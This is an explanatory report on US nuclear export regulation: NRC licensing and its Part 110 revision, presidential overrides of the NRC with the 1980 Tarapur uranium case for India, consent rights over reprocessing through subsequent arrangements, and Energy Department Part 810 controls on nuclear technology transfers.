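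The best clue to its content is in the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), which shows that the project absorbed two earlier ones. One would align heavy-water controls with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and the other concerns advanced reactors. In the paper proposing the advanced-reactor project, NRC staff explained that Part 110 was drafted with light- and heavy-water reactors in mind, which leaves exporters of other designs unsure what the rules cover. A molten-salt reactor, for instance, can have its fuel dissolved in the coolant, so it fits awkwardly with a list built around pressure vessels and control rods.

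The last clear sign of the rule's status is from May 2026, when the NRC (2026) still counted it among the rules under development. In December 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, listed the rule for January 30, 2026. In February the NRC moved it to June 18. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives August 27. The timeline was last updated on September 1, after that date, but it neither marks the rule as completed nor gives a date for it to take effect. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) doesn't show the rule in White House review either, but this proves little because only rules that the White House considers significant go through that review. The President's deadline was November 23, 2026, though by September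 the NRC expected to finish many of the other rules in early 2027.

Exporters may not see the rule's text before it is final. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists no comment period for the rule, though it lists one for most of the others. Agencies may skip public comment on matters of foreign affairs, and the NRC has often done so for Part 110.

The rule cannot repeal the tests in Sections 127 and 128, because only Congress can do that. The NRC has more freedom to change the parts of the system it designed itself, such as the general licenses, the equipment lists and the choice of cases that go to the Commissioners. The rule might make very little difference to an exporter of fuel to Mexico, but it could considerably affect a company selling a new kind of reactor, whose exports now go to the Commissioners.

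## When the President overrules the regulator

If the executive branch wants a nuclear export and the NRC refuses the license, the President can authorize the export anyway, and Congress then has a limited time to object. The NRC, however, cannot license an export that the executive branch opposes. President Carter used the override power in 1978 and 1980, both times to send uranium to India. The U.S. Code notes on export licensing list no override since then.

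### Two ways around a failed test

Section 126 lets the President override the NRC when the executive branch has judged an export harmless but the NRC has not issued the license because it cannot make the findings the law requires. The NRC must publish its decision, with its reasons and any separate opinions. To authorize the export, the President must then determine that withholding it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation objectives, or would otherwise "jeopardize the common defense and security". The President can therefore authorize an export that does not meet the licensing criteria if refusing it would do more harm than allowing it.

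The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* sets out a narrower waiver under Section 128. The President uses it before the NRC decides, and it removes only the full-scope safeguards test.

| | Override (Section 126) | Waiver (Section 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the NRC refuses or runs far past its deadline | Before the NRC decides |
| What it removes | The NRC's refusal, whatever the grounds | The full-scope safeguards test |
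| Who permits the export | The President, by executive order | The NRC, if the export meets the other tests |
| Reach | The exports named in the order | The country, with yearly review by Congress |
| If Congress objects | The exports cannot go | The export cannot go, and others that need the test are generally barred until the next Congress |

Both provisions give Congress 60 days to pass a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but does not go to the President for signature. Adjournments of more than three days do not count toward the 60, so the period can last a whole summer.

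### An old contract and a new law

On August 8, 1963, the United States and India signed a cooperation agreement for a single project, a 380-megawatt power station with two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. Washington offered a loan of up to $80 million. The terms were 40 years at 0.75 percent interest, according to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India for the Tarapur Power Reactors* (1980).

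The agreement was also the first under a new American policy of guaranteeing foreign reactors a long-term fuel supply, as an official explained in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The United States committed to sell the station's enriched uranium for 25 years, and India committed to buy it. They then signed a supply contract. India promised to use only American fuel at Tarapur, to keep it under safeguards, and not to reprocess it without American consent. The agreement ran until 1993.

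The plutonium for India's test of May 1974 came from the Canadian-supplied reactor, not from Tarapur. The United States had told India in 1970 that American materials, which included that reactor's heavy water, were not to be used in nuclear explosives of any kind. India maintained that a peaceful explosion did not break any promise it had made. After the test, the United States got India to commit explicitly to using Tarapur fuel only for the power station's needs.

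The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed on March 10, 1978, made full-scope safeguards a condition of further supply. Congress gave existing customers a grace period, applying the condition only to applications filed after September 10, 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" after March 10, 1980. India had accepted safeguards on Tarapur but refused them on the plants it had built for itself unless every other country, including the nuclear-weapon states, did the same. The United States had therefore added a condition to a contract that still had more than a decade to run.

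### Three decisions at the NRC

The NRC split 2–2 on the first Indian application after the law passed, so it could not issue a license. Carter authorized the shipment on April 27, 1978, by Executive Order 12055. The shipment was small, about 7 tons according to LCV's *Uranium Export to India* (1978), and an attempt in the House to block it failed.

In March 1979 the Commission voted 3–2 to approve another shipment, of about 17 metric tons. John Ahearne, who voted with the majority, gave weight to the conduct of Prime Minister Morarji Desai, whose government had turned away from further nuclear explosions.

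Two more fuel applications came in September 1978 and August 1979. Desai had left office by the time the second arrived, and the NRC asked the State Department what the change of leadership meant. Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister during the 1974 test, returned to power in January 1980 and did not rule out more "peaceful" experiments. The State Department answered the NRC on May 7, 1980, two months after the grace period ended.

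On May 16 the NRC refused both fuel applications and five applications for spare parts. The vote was 4–0, and the absent commissioner, Richard Kennedy, recorded that he would also have voted to refuse them.

The legal dispute was over the words "would occur". The State Department read them as referring to the date the applicant had planned, which for both shipments fell before March 10, 1980. The NRC read them as a fixed cutoff. The grammar gives State's reading some support, because Congress wrote "is filed" for one deadline and "would occur" for the other. But that reading would let an application sit in the government for years and still escape the test, which is hard to reconcile with a grace period. The commissioners also doubted India's assurances under the older criteria, since India treated its promises as binding only while the United States kept supplying fuel.

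They added that their refusal "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other". Kennedy agreed that the exports failed the tests but said he would support a presidential order allowing them.

### Carter's order

Carter signed Executive Order 12218 on June 19, 1980. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that the order covered 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, though senators and newspapers usually said 38 tons. He adopted the State Department's reading of the grace period so that the order would not set a precedent for waiving full-scope safeguards.

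Warren Christopher, the Deputy Secretary of State, defended the order in the Senate. The United States had already sent more than 200 tons of fuel to Tarapur, and the spent fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. Christopher argued that if the supply stopped, India would probably consider itself free of its 1963 promises. It might then reprocess the fuel or withdraw it from IAEA safeguards, which no country had done before. He said that sending the uranium would preserve India's obligations for "another year or two" and leave time for talks. The State Department also worried about America's reputation as a supplier and about the Soviet Union. The Soviets had just invaded Afghanistan, had agreed to a $1.6 billion arms deal with India, and were offering to supply Tarapur's fuel.

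Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, replied that this argument would justify every shipment until 1993. Each delivery would eventually add to the plutonium that India could threaten to use, so the case for giving in would get stronger. He thought exempting the country whose test had prompted the law would severely damage it, because other countries would ask for the same treatment.

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, called the plutonium a hostage and suggested that the United States get it back by writing off part of the Tarapur loan in exchange for the spent fuel. He was also less worried about Soviet supply, since Moscow generally made its customers return their spent fuel. As for America's reputation, Japanese and European officials had told him that they saw their own position as different from India's, and that continued shipments to India made American policy look unserious.

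It wasn't clear that India needed all the uranium yet. NRC staff estimated that the fuel already supplied would run one reactor until December 1982 and the other until May 1983. The State Department also counted the needs of the Indian factory that turned the uranium into fuel assemblies, and the factory would run short about 18 months earlier. Even on that basis, the second shipment could wait until September 1981. Senator John Glenn pointed out that the 1963 agreement limited India's stock to what the station needed for efficient operation, and asked whether the second shipment would itself break the agreement. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie thought that sending the first shipment alone would satisfy the American obligation. He seems right, and this weakens the case for authorizing both shipments at once.

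On September 10 the foreign affairs committees of both houses voted against the sale. The Senate committee's vote was 8–7, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*. The full House rejected the sale on September 18 by 298–98, but six days later the Senate defeated the resolution of disapproval by 48–46. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, quoting the New York Times, records that Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. The export could go ahead because blocking it required both houses, though it would have been blocked if two senators had switched sides.

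### Which side the later record supports

The United States stopped supplying Tarapur anyway. On November 30, 1982, the United States and India amended their 1963 agreement through an exchange of notes, listed in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation*, and France took over as fuel supplier. India kept the station under safeguards and negotiated new ones with the IAEA when the agreement expired in 1993.

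Supporters of the sale were probably right that safeguards at Tarapur depended on someone supplying fuel, but the supplier didn't have to be the United States. They were wrong about US influence. After the Senate vote, the White House said it hoped its talks would bring all of India's nuclear plants under safeguards. India never agreed to that, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, judges that Carter's earlier visit to India, in 1978, also achieved little of substance.

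The opponents overestimated the damage to the law. No series of overrides for other countries followed, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group later adopted the same condition. The close Senate vote may be one reason there was no such series, since it would have made a third order for India unattractive. French fuel also removed the need for one. On the whole, the record supports the opponents' view of what the United States would gain from the sale, but not their view of what it would lose.

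The change of terms also caused lasting resentment. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, still complained that the American cutoff had left Tarapur "high and dry". He dates the cutoff to the mid-1970s, which is too early, but the grievance was real and affected later diplomacy. According to Chellaney, Washington gave India political assurances under their 2008 cooperation agreement that it would end cooperation only in extraordinary circumstances.

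### The veto after Chadha

Carter had doubted from the start that Congress could overturn his decisions without giving him a chance to veto the result. In June 1983 the Supreme Court largely agreed in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case in which the House alone had reversed an executive branch decision. The Court held that when Congress acts to change people's legal rights or duties, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the President. A concurrent resolution does not meet this standard because it passes both houses but does not go to the President.

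According to the U.S. Code notes, Congress fixed the procedure for cooperation agreements in 1985 by replacing the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution that must become law. It left the concurrent resolution in Sections 126 and 128. Kerr and Nikitin call a concurrent resolution under these sections "arguably unconstitutional" and note that Congress could pass a joint resolution or a bill instead. The President could veto either, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

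The 1980 votes show how much difference this makes. The House voted against the sale by well over two-thirds. In the Senate, with 94 members voting, opponents had 46 votes, which left them two switched votes short of blocking the export under the old procedure. Overriding a veto under the new one would have taken 63 votes, 17 more than they had.

No court has ruled on the veto in Section 126 itself. A challenger could also argue that Congress would not have given the President the override without the veto, and a court that agreed might strike down both.

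### What the refusal was worth

The export went ahead despite the NRC's refusal in 1980. The State Department had told the Commission beforehand that Carter was prepared to overrule it. Kennedy objected to the whole arrangement, writing that foreign governments would hear the State Department and an independent agency contradict each other and would not know which spoke for the United States.

Still, without the NRC, the State Department's reading of "would occur" would have settled the matter, and the uranium would have gone out within the grace period with no presidential finding and no vote in Congress. The NRC's refusal forced Carter to explain publicly why withholding the fuel would be worse than sending it, and the administration had to defend that explanation for three months in an election year. The hearings also put the NRC's estimates of India's fuel needs into print, including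 one the agency had marked for limited official use.

The refusal was influential partly because the commissioners applied the law rather than simply voting for the policy they preferred. Ahearne, Hendrie and Kennedy had all supported the 1979 shipment, but all three found that the 1980 exports failed the legal tests. An office inside the State Department would have found it much harder to conclude that about a sale the Secretary wanted. Since *Chadha*, a President who overrules the NRC needs the support of only a little over a third of one house to sustain a veto, so the published refusal now matters more in making it politically difficult to overrule the agency.

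## American consent after the export has left

The plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel formed inside the reactors from American uranium, and the United States claimed a say in whether India could separate it. Countries that sign a cooperation agreement with the United States today accept a similar claim. The US government gives its consent through "subsequent arrangements" under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act.

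### What the approvals cover

The U.S. Code's *42 USC 2160* defines "subsequent arrangements" broadly. The term covers any arrangement a US agency makes about cooperation with another country, except purely private or domestic ones, if it concerns one of several subjects. These include transfers that need American approval, the storage or disposal of used fuel, physical security, safeguards, and anything else the President finds important for preventing proliferation. Reprocessing isn't listed by name, but it clearly counts because the section later sets special rules for it.

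Many of the approvals concern routine trade. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2020), the part of the Energy Department that handles these requests, gave notice of a retransfer of 5,250 metric tons of natural uranium from Canada to the Netherlands, where Urenco would enrich it. Transfers for storage also need consent. The Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013) describes one from an Australian research reactor to warehouses in Buenos Aires, and lists the American export licenses under which Australia first obtained the material.

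Partners also need US consent to alter certain material "in form or content", for instance by converting or blending it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2022) describes a Norwegian institute's plan to blend old highly enriched uranium down to 3.5 percent and cast it into metal ingots for storage. Norway had to ask for consent even though this would make the material less dangerous. The ingots stay under the agreement until both governments agree that the material is no longer usable and Norway has put it in a final disposal site.

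### From Sydney to La Hague

The United States pays closer attention to reprocessing. Australia's OPAL research reactor, near Sydney, runs on low-enriched uranium, some of it American. Under a 2017 agreement between France and Australia, the French company Orano reprocesses the spent fuel at La Hague in Normandy. The work runs until the end of 2034, Orano keeps the recovered plutonium and uranium, and the waste goes back to Australia (Schneider, 2018, *France signs agreement with Australia on research reactor fuel reprocessing*). France and Australia also need US consent because part of the fuel came from the United States.

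The Energy Department decides on such a request with the State Department's concurrence, after consulting the NRC and the Defense Department. If any of the four thinks the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department has 60 days to write an unclassified assessment of whether the safeguards and peaceful-use promises are adequate. The Energy Department can't publish its notice until it has the assessment or the 60 days run out.

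The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) covers 186 spent fuel assemblies from the OPAL reactor. They contained about 425 kilograms of uranium, still enriched to 11.22 percent after use, and 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. An official signed the approval on April 30, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register on May 8. With the usual fifteen-day wait, the arrangement could take effect no earlier than May 23.

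A second waiting period ran alongside the first. Before approving reprocessing, the Energy Department must send its reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and wait fifteen days of continuous session. The same applies before it lets a partner send spent fuel to a third country for reprocessing, or lets anyone retransfer more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. Congress has no special power to block the arrangement during this time. It would have to pass a law in about two weeks, so the wait mostly gives members a chance to object.

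The Australian notice contains the usual "not inimical" finding and a second finding that the transfer will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. It gives no reasons for either. Apperley (2025) reported that a ship took spent OPAL fuel to France in early September. This was probably the fuel covered by the notice, though Apperley doesn't give the number of assemblies.

### Timely warning

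Congress requires the finding about proliferation risk for plants that had not handled power reactor fuel before March 10, 1978, and for retransfers of more than 500 grams of separated plutonium to countries without nuclear weapons. For older plants, the Energy Department need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. La Hague had reprocessed power reactor fuel before that date, although its present production lines are newer, and the department made the stricter finding anyway.

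In applying the stricter test, the Secretaries of Energy and State must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of when the diverting country could turn the material into a bomb.

Timely warning is very hard to achieve for separated plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a government would need one to three months to make weapon components from plutonium still inside spent fuel, but only one to three weeks from pure plutonium oxide and seven to ten days from plutonium metal. Even an inspector who noticed the loss of separated plutonium on the first day could give only a few weeks' warning. If Congress had made timely warning a strict condition, a new reprocessing plant in a country without nuclear weapons would probably never have qualified.

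Congress made timely warning of diversion the most important factor rather than a requirement, so the Secretaries can approve a plant on other grounds, such as the country's record and its alliance with the United States. The statute also says it is not intended to prohibit, "permanently or unconditionally", foreign countries from reprocessing American-supplied fuel. In practice, the test guides what officials worry about but does not stop an administration that wants to give approval.

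### Plutonium the United States never shipped

These rules apply both to American exports and to material "produced through the use of" them. If they applied only to the exports, consent rights would cover little of importance, because fresh reactor fuel cannot make a bomb and nobody would want to reprocess it. The plutonium forms only when the buyer uses the fuel.

In the unusual Norwegian case, the notice lists 625 grams of uranium-233 among the material under American obligations, although the original fuel was uranium highly enriched in uranium-235. The uranium-233 almost certainly formed from thorium in the same fuel rods during irradiation.

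Exporting a reactor has the widest effect, because all the plutonium made in it falls under American consent rights, whoever supplied the fuel. When American fuel is used in another country's reactor, the rights cover only a share of the plutonium. Exported know-how brings plutonium under these rights only if it is sensitive nuclear technology, which does not include ordinary reactor designs. This matters in Europe, where American design licenses helped several countries build their own reactor industries. As the Act reads, plutonium from a French-built reactor based on an American design is outside the consent rights unless American material was used to make the plutonium.

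The United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) narrowed the principle a little further in their *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, which defines equipment as a complete reactor, plus anything else the two sides jointly designate. An American coolant pump in a European reactor therefore doesn't make the reactor's plutonium subject to American consent, even though the NRC licenses the pump as a facility.

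### Sharing out the plutonium

Once uranium from several countries has gone through a reactor together, nobody can tell which atoms of plutonium came from whose fuel. The Euratom agreement settles the question by arithmetic:

plutonium under US consent = total plutonium × (American material used ÷ all material used)

Take a reactor that receives 20 metric tons of fuel, which later contains about 1 percent plutonium, or 200 kilograms.

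| Reactor | American fuel in the load | Plutonium under US consent |
|---|---|---|
| Built in Europe | none | none |
| Built in Europe | 5 of 20 tons | 50 kg |
| Built in Europe | all 20 tons | 200 kg |
| Exported from the United States | any amount, including none | 200 kg |

American material can be a small share of a transfer that needs American consent. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* for Korean-made fuel going to the United Arab Emirates, which could take effect from January 2017, covers 302 assemblies but only about 9 tons of American uranium oxide. Each assembly of this type holds more than 400 kilograms of uranium, so American uranium apparently made up around 6 percent of the total.

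The Department of Energy calls material "obligated" when it is subject to an agreement's terms. The obligation is an accounting entry that isn't tied to any particular piece of material. One batch can have several obligations at once, for example when an American company enriches Australian uranium. The Euratom agreement's accounting principles include fungibility, which means that identical materials are interchangeable, and equivalence, which means that a company can't move an obligation onto material of lower quality.

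Companies can therefore trade obligations without moving any material. If one company has 100 tons of American-obligated uranium in Canada and another has 100 tons of Australian-obligated uranium of the same kind in the Netherlands, they can swap the obligations with their governments' approval.

This saves a lot of shipping, but the accounts can stop matching the material. American plants also hold foreign-obligated material, and in 2016 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that some had carried negative balances for long periods after making exchanges without enough of the material on hand to cover them. GAO warned that this could put the United States in breach of its agreements. By June 2019, according to GAO, the National Nuclear Security Administration had set up a report to monitor each plant's balance and was preparing a handbook on the rules.

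American records have also been poor at showing where exported material is. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) found that the US tracking system did not follow American material from one plant to another inside a foreign country, or show whether anyone had reprocessed it. Officials were then negotiating for annual reports from Euratom, but these would give only total quantities, with no breakdown by country or plant. Totals are enough to show how much plutonium needs consent, but they would be little help in finding a missing batch, which is the job of Euratom and IAEA inspectors.

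### Asking each time, or once for thirty years

According to Kerr and Nikitin, the first subsequent arrangement, in August 1978, concerned a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. For some years afterwards, the United States decided such requests case by case. Its agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland in 1984 and 1985 were the first in which it gave approval in advance for the life of the agreement.

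In 1988 the United States gave Japan much broader consent. For 30 years, Japan could reprocess American-obligated fuel at home, or send it to Europe for reprocessing and bring back the plutonium. The consent also covered Japanese plants that had not yet been built. GAO advised Congress that the agreement did not provide the guarantees of prior approval that Section 123 requires, since Congress had apparently expected each request to be approved separately. The Senate nevertheless voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block the agreement.

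The Europeans started from a stronger position because their old agreement did not require American consent to reprocessing. They regarded the 1978 law as an intrusion, and GAO thought slow case-by-case approvals had apparently made them more suspicious. Under the 1996 agreement, they may reprocess American-obligated material in listed plants, including La Hague. They can add a plant by notifying the United States, which has 30 days to reply and may only confirm receipt. The OPAL fuel needed its own approval to leave Australia, but once in France it came under these standing terms.

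Other advance approvals use lists of countries. Euratom members can send American-obligated low-enriched uranium, though not spent fuel for reprocessing, to any country on a list that the United States provides. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2019) proposed adding eight countries, including Egypt, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which was then preparing to leave Euratom. A paper by the NRC (1998) describes an Energy Department proposal to let Euratom return plutonium from Swiss spent fuel to Switzerland over the long term.

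India wanted similar treatment. According to the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing*, it obtained consent for the 40-year life of its 2008 agreement. Accounts of the talks suggest that it insisted on this as a sign of its status as an advanced nuclear state. The consent required India to build a new plant and the two governments to agree on procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) notes that India reportedly would not sign contracts with American reactor companies until the procedures were settled.

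The United States and India signed the resulting *Arrangements and Procedures* in July 2010. It covers two new plants rather than one. India planned to build them beside its American-supplied reactors, arguing that this would avoid transporting spent fuel and plutonium (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Both plants must be open to IAEA safeguards. India must provide design information as early as possible, leave room for inspectors' instruments, provide an on-site laboratory if the agency wants one, and clean out the process lines every year so that inspectors can measure what is there. American teams of up to ten people may visit within six months of a plant's opening and then once every five years, but only to discuss physical protection, and they may not use any equipment.

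| Arrangement | What the partner gained | What the United States gained |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1988 | Thirty years of predictable approval, including for future plants | A new agreement on the terms of the 1978 law |
| Euratom, 1996 | Standing approval for listed plants, and the right to add more by notice | A formal consent right it had lacked, a power to suspend it, and the return of trade that had stopped when the old agreement expired |
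| India, 2010 | Approval for 40 years, and the status that went with it | Safeguards on two new plants, and a better chance of selling reactors |

The United States gave up most of its leverage in return. It can suspend its consent to European reprocessing only on "objective evidence" of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The President must make the decision personally, and the suspension must cover all European reprocessing of American-obligated material, not just one suspect plant. GAO found it "difficult to envision" a situation serious enough to justify this. The Indian terms allow suspension at a single plant, but for no longer than three months unless the suspending government gives specific reasons to extend it. After six months of suspension, the two governments must discuss compensation for the harm to India's economy.

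The drawback of advance consent is clearest in Japan, which held about 44 metric tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, mostly in Europe. That is enough for more than 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The United States could have withheld approvals until Japan used up some of that stock if it had kept case-by-case consent, but it consented in advance and has had to rely on persuasion. It gave up less in Europe, because the plants were already running and the old agreement gave it no say over them. The Indian deal brought the United States little for years, because India's 2010 nuclear liability law kept American reactor companies away.

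### If a partner reprocesses without asking

If a partner reprocessed American-obligated fuel in its own safeguarded plant without advance consent, it would break only its promise to the United States. The NPT allows reprocessing under safeguards, so IAEA inspectors might have nothing to report.

Under Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must stop nuclear exports to a country if the President determines that it has materially violated its cooperation agreement, for example by reprocessing fuel without American consent. The President can decline to make that determination, or make it and then waive the cutoff. Congress can block a waiver only by passing a joint resolution. Getting the material back is harder, because the right of return that Section 123 requires covers nuclear tests and the end of safeguards, but not unauthorized reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates'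 agreement is an exception, because it allows the United States to demand its material back if the country reprocesses any fuel. Even where the right exists, using it can be expensive. Under the Euratom agreement, the United States would have to pay fair market value and the costs of removal.

The main sanction is to stop selling, and it has worked best on countries that depended on American supply. Japan had finished its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, by 1977, but most of its spent fuel came from the United States, and the Carter administration objected to reprocessing it. Japan waited to start until the two governments agreed on a trial of up to 99 tons over two years. Taiwan gave up work related to reprocessing under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988. It relied on the United States for both reactor fuel and security, and security was probably the stronger reason.

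In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s, from uranium they had irradiated in an American-supplied research reactor. Under the terms that Section 123 now requires, the separation would have needed American consent. The consent rule did not prevent the work or bring it to light. The United States did not cut off cooperation, which was reasonable for such a small and old experiment.

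India is the hardest case to interpret. Chellaney noted in 2010 that American-origin spent fuel had been accumulating at Tarapur for nearly 40 years. India had a reprocessing plant on the same site and the 1963 agreement had long expired, yet the fuel was still in storage pending a new plant. Leaving it unreprocessed kept other suppliers willing to sell fuel for the station and later helped India's case for the 2008 agreement. India also gave up fairly little by doing so, because it could extract plutonium from its own reactors' spent fuel without anyone's permission.

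The American threat to stop supplying fuel is weaker now. Until the mid-1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. Buyers can now turn to Russian or European companies. The partners with the largest reprocessing programs have also had advance consent for decades, so they have had no refusal to defy.

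## How the Energy Department controls know-how

American consent rights apply to fuel, reactors and the plutonium made in them, but not to ordinary reactor know-how. The Energy Department therefore has to make its main decision before an American engineer hands over a drawing or answers a question. Its power comes from Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, nobody may "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorization. Either a cooperation agreement, or a subsequent arrangement under one, must specifically authorize the work, or the Secretary of Energy must authorize it after determining that it is not inimical to American interests. Companies nearly always seek the Secretary's authorization.

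The prohibition does not mention drawings, training or power reactors, but uranium-fueled reactors produce plutonium, so anyone who helps design or operate one indirectly takes part in producing special nuclear material. This is a broad reading of "indirectly", since most utilities want the electricity and treat the plutonium as waste. But the reading is decades old, and Congress has amended the section without narrowing it. In 2004 Congress broadened the section by adding "development", which makes it harder to argue that help with an unbuilt design falls outside the law.

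The Energy Department's regulation, Part 810, turns this prohibition into a list of controlled activities. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first full rewrite of Part 810 since 1986, replaced "U.S. persons" with "persons". The rule can apply to a foreign citizen working for an American company or to the company's subsidiary abroad.

### What counts as technology

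Part 810 defines technology as technical data or assistance needed for the development, production or use of a listed plant or its specially designed equipment. Technical data means recorded information, such as blueprints, specifications, manuals and computer codes. Assistance means instruction, training, skills and consulting, with or without documents.

"Development" runs from the first design concepts to pilot production, and "production" from construction to quality assurance. "Use" means any one of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing. The Commerce export rules list the same six activities but generally require all of them together, so a repair manual on its own is more likely to need permission under the nuclear rule.

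There is no minimum amount either. According to the Department of Energy, a "mechanistic" threshold would not suit technology, because each case depends on what the knowledge is, who gets it and what they will do with it. That seems right, but it leaves exporters without a measure as convenient as the effective kilogram. A company that is unsure can ask the department, which normally answers within 30 days, but only a written interpretation by its General Counsel binds the department.

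A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national, in the United States or elsewhere. The department treats it as an export to the person's country of citizenship, even if they live in another country. For example, a release to a Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for twenty years without becoming Canadian counts as an export to China. People with US green cards, refugee status or asylum are not foreign nationals for this purpose, and neither are dual citizens who hold US citizenship.

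| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Outside Part 810 | Public information, results of fundamental research, uranium mining and milling, fusion reactors, steam turbines and other equipment that any power station has |
| Depends mainly on the destination | Design, construction and operation of power and research reactors, uranium conversion, making uranium fuel |
| Always needs a specific authorization | Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, making fuel that contains plutonium, reactors built to produce plutonium |

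For the middle row, a general authorization covers transfers to the countries on the department's list. For the last row, which includes enrichment technology, an American company has to apply whatever the destination, even Britain. Neither type of authorization covers classified information, or work that the exporter knows will help someone make a nuclear explosive.

### From application to report

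An American reactor designer that wants to share unpublished core drawings with a utility in a country not on the list must apply to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs Part 810. It cannot share the drawings until the application is approved. The application identifies the company and any foreign owners, the recipient, the technology, its approximate value and any retransfers the company expects.

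An NNSA officer gets a technical review from one of the department's laboratories and drafts a recommendation. The department sends the draft to the State Department for concurrence and to Commerce, Defense and the NRC for consultation, and they should reply within 30 days. A 2015 law also gave the Director of National Intelligence a role in decisions on transfers to China and Russia. For technologies the Secretary has identified as critical, the department must notify Congress 14 days before authorizing a transfer to either country, and the notice must state whether any agency objected.

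Meanwhile, the American embassy asks the foreign government for written nonproliferation assurances, which typically promise peaceful use and no retransfer without American consent. The State Department won't concur until it has them, and waiting for them causes the most delay. A deemed export inside the United States doesn't need these assurances, because the recipient is a person rather than a foreign project.

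Section 810.9 lists what the Secretary considers. The list includes:

- whether a cooperation agreement is in force
- whether the country belongs to the NPT and keeps its nonproliferation commitments
- whether it has full-scope safeguards
- how much the technology would add to what the country can already do
- whether other suppliers offer something comparable

The Secretary weighs these factors and can approve a transfer to a country that does badly on several of them, whereas an export licensed by the NRC must meet the NRC's criteria. A transfer of sensitive nuclear technology must also meet Sections 127 and 128 of the Act, and the Secretary takes into account whether the country has an Additional Protocol in force and follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

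In the fiscal year that ended in September 2019, the department closed 48 applications for specific authorizations, according to the Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020). The Secretary approved 24 and denied 4. Applicants withdrew 15, and the department returned the other 5 without a decision. Outright refusals are uncommon, but some of the companies that withdrew probably expected a refusal.

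A company with a specific authorization must report within 30 days of starting the work and again within 30 days of ending it. Companies with a general authorization must also report within 30 days of starting. In the same fiscal year, the department reviewed more than 600 reports on generally authorized work, compared with about 75 on specifically authorized work. Most of the work reported to the department therefore never went through an individual review.

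After a transfer, the department controls the technology largely through a contract between the exporter and the recipient. The exporter must have the recipient agree not to pass on controlled technology without the department's consent where the rule requires it. The department judges such a retransfer as if the American company were sending the technology directly to the final user. If a Canadian company asks for technology for a reactor in a third country, the department considers that country's status rather than Canada's.

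These promises can matter decades later. In 2022 Westinghouse sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, arguing that the Korean company's reactor derived from an American design and that offering it to Poland and other customers required permission under Part 810. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2023 without deciding whether that was true, because the Act leaves enforcement to the government. A supplier can enforce its contract with a recipient, but not the export rule. The companies settled in early 2025.

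### Where the line falls

Part 810 doesn't apply when a physicist at an American university publishes a paper on how fuel behaves in a reactor core, because the rule excludes public technology and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exclusion applies even before publication, as long as the author has clearance to release the paper and clearly intends to publish all the results. Corporate funding doesn't change this by itself, but if the sponsor may first remove whatever it wants to keep as a trade secret, the research is no longer "fundamental" and the rule covers it. After publication, the author could still come under the rule by coaching a foreign reactor builder on how to apply the paper, because the rule also covers assistance.

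Whether a plant visit involves a controlled transfer depends on what the visitors learn. Foreign engineers who tour an American nuclear plant and hear only what is in its brochures receive nothing controlled, and the rule does not cover the turbine hall. If their hosts explain unpublished details of the reactor's control system, that is a transfer to each visitor's country, even if no one carries anything away. A general authorization covers visits that compare safety practice, such as those arranged by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but the organizer must notify the department and get its approval beforehand.

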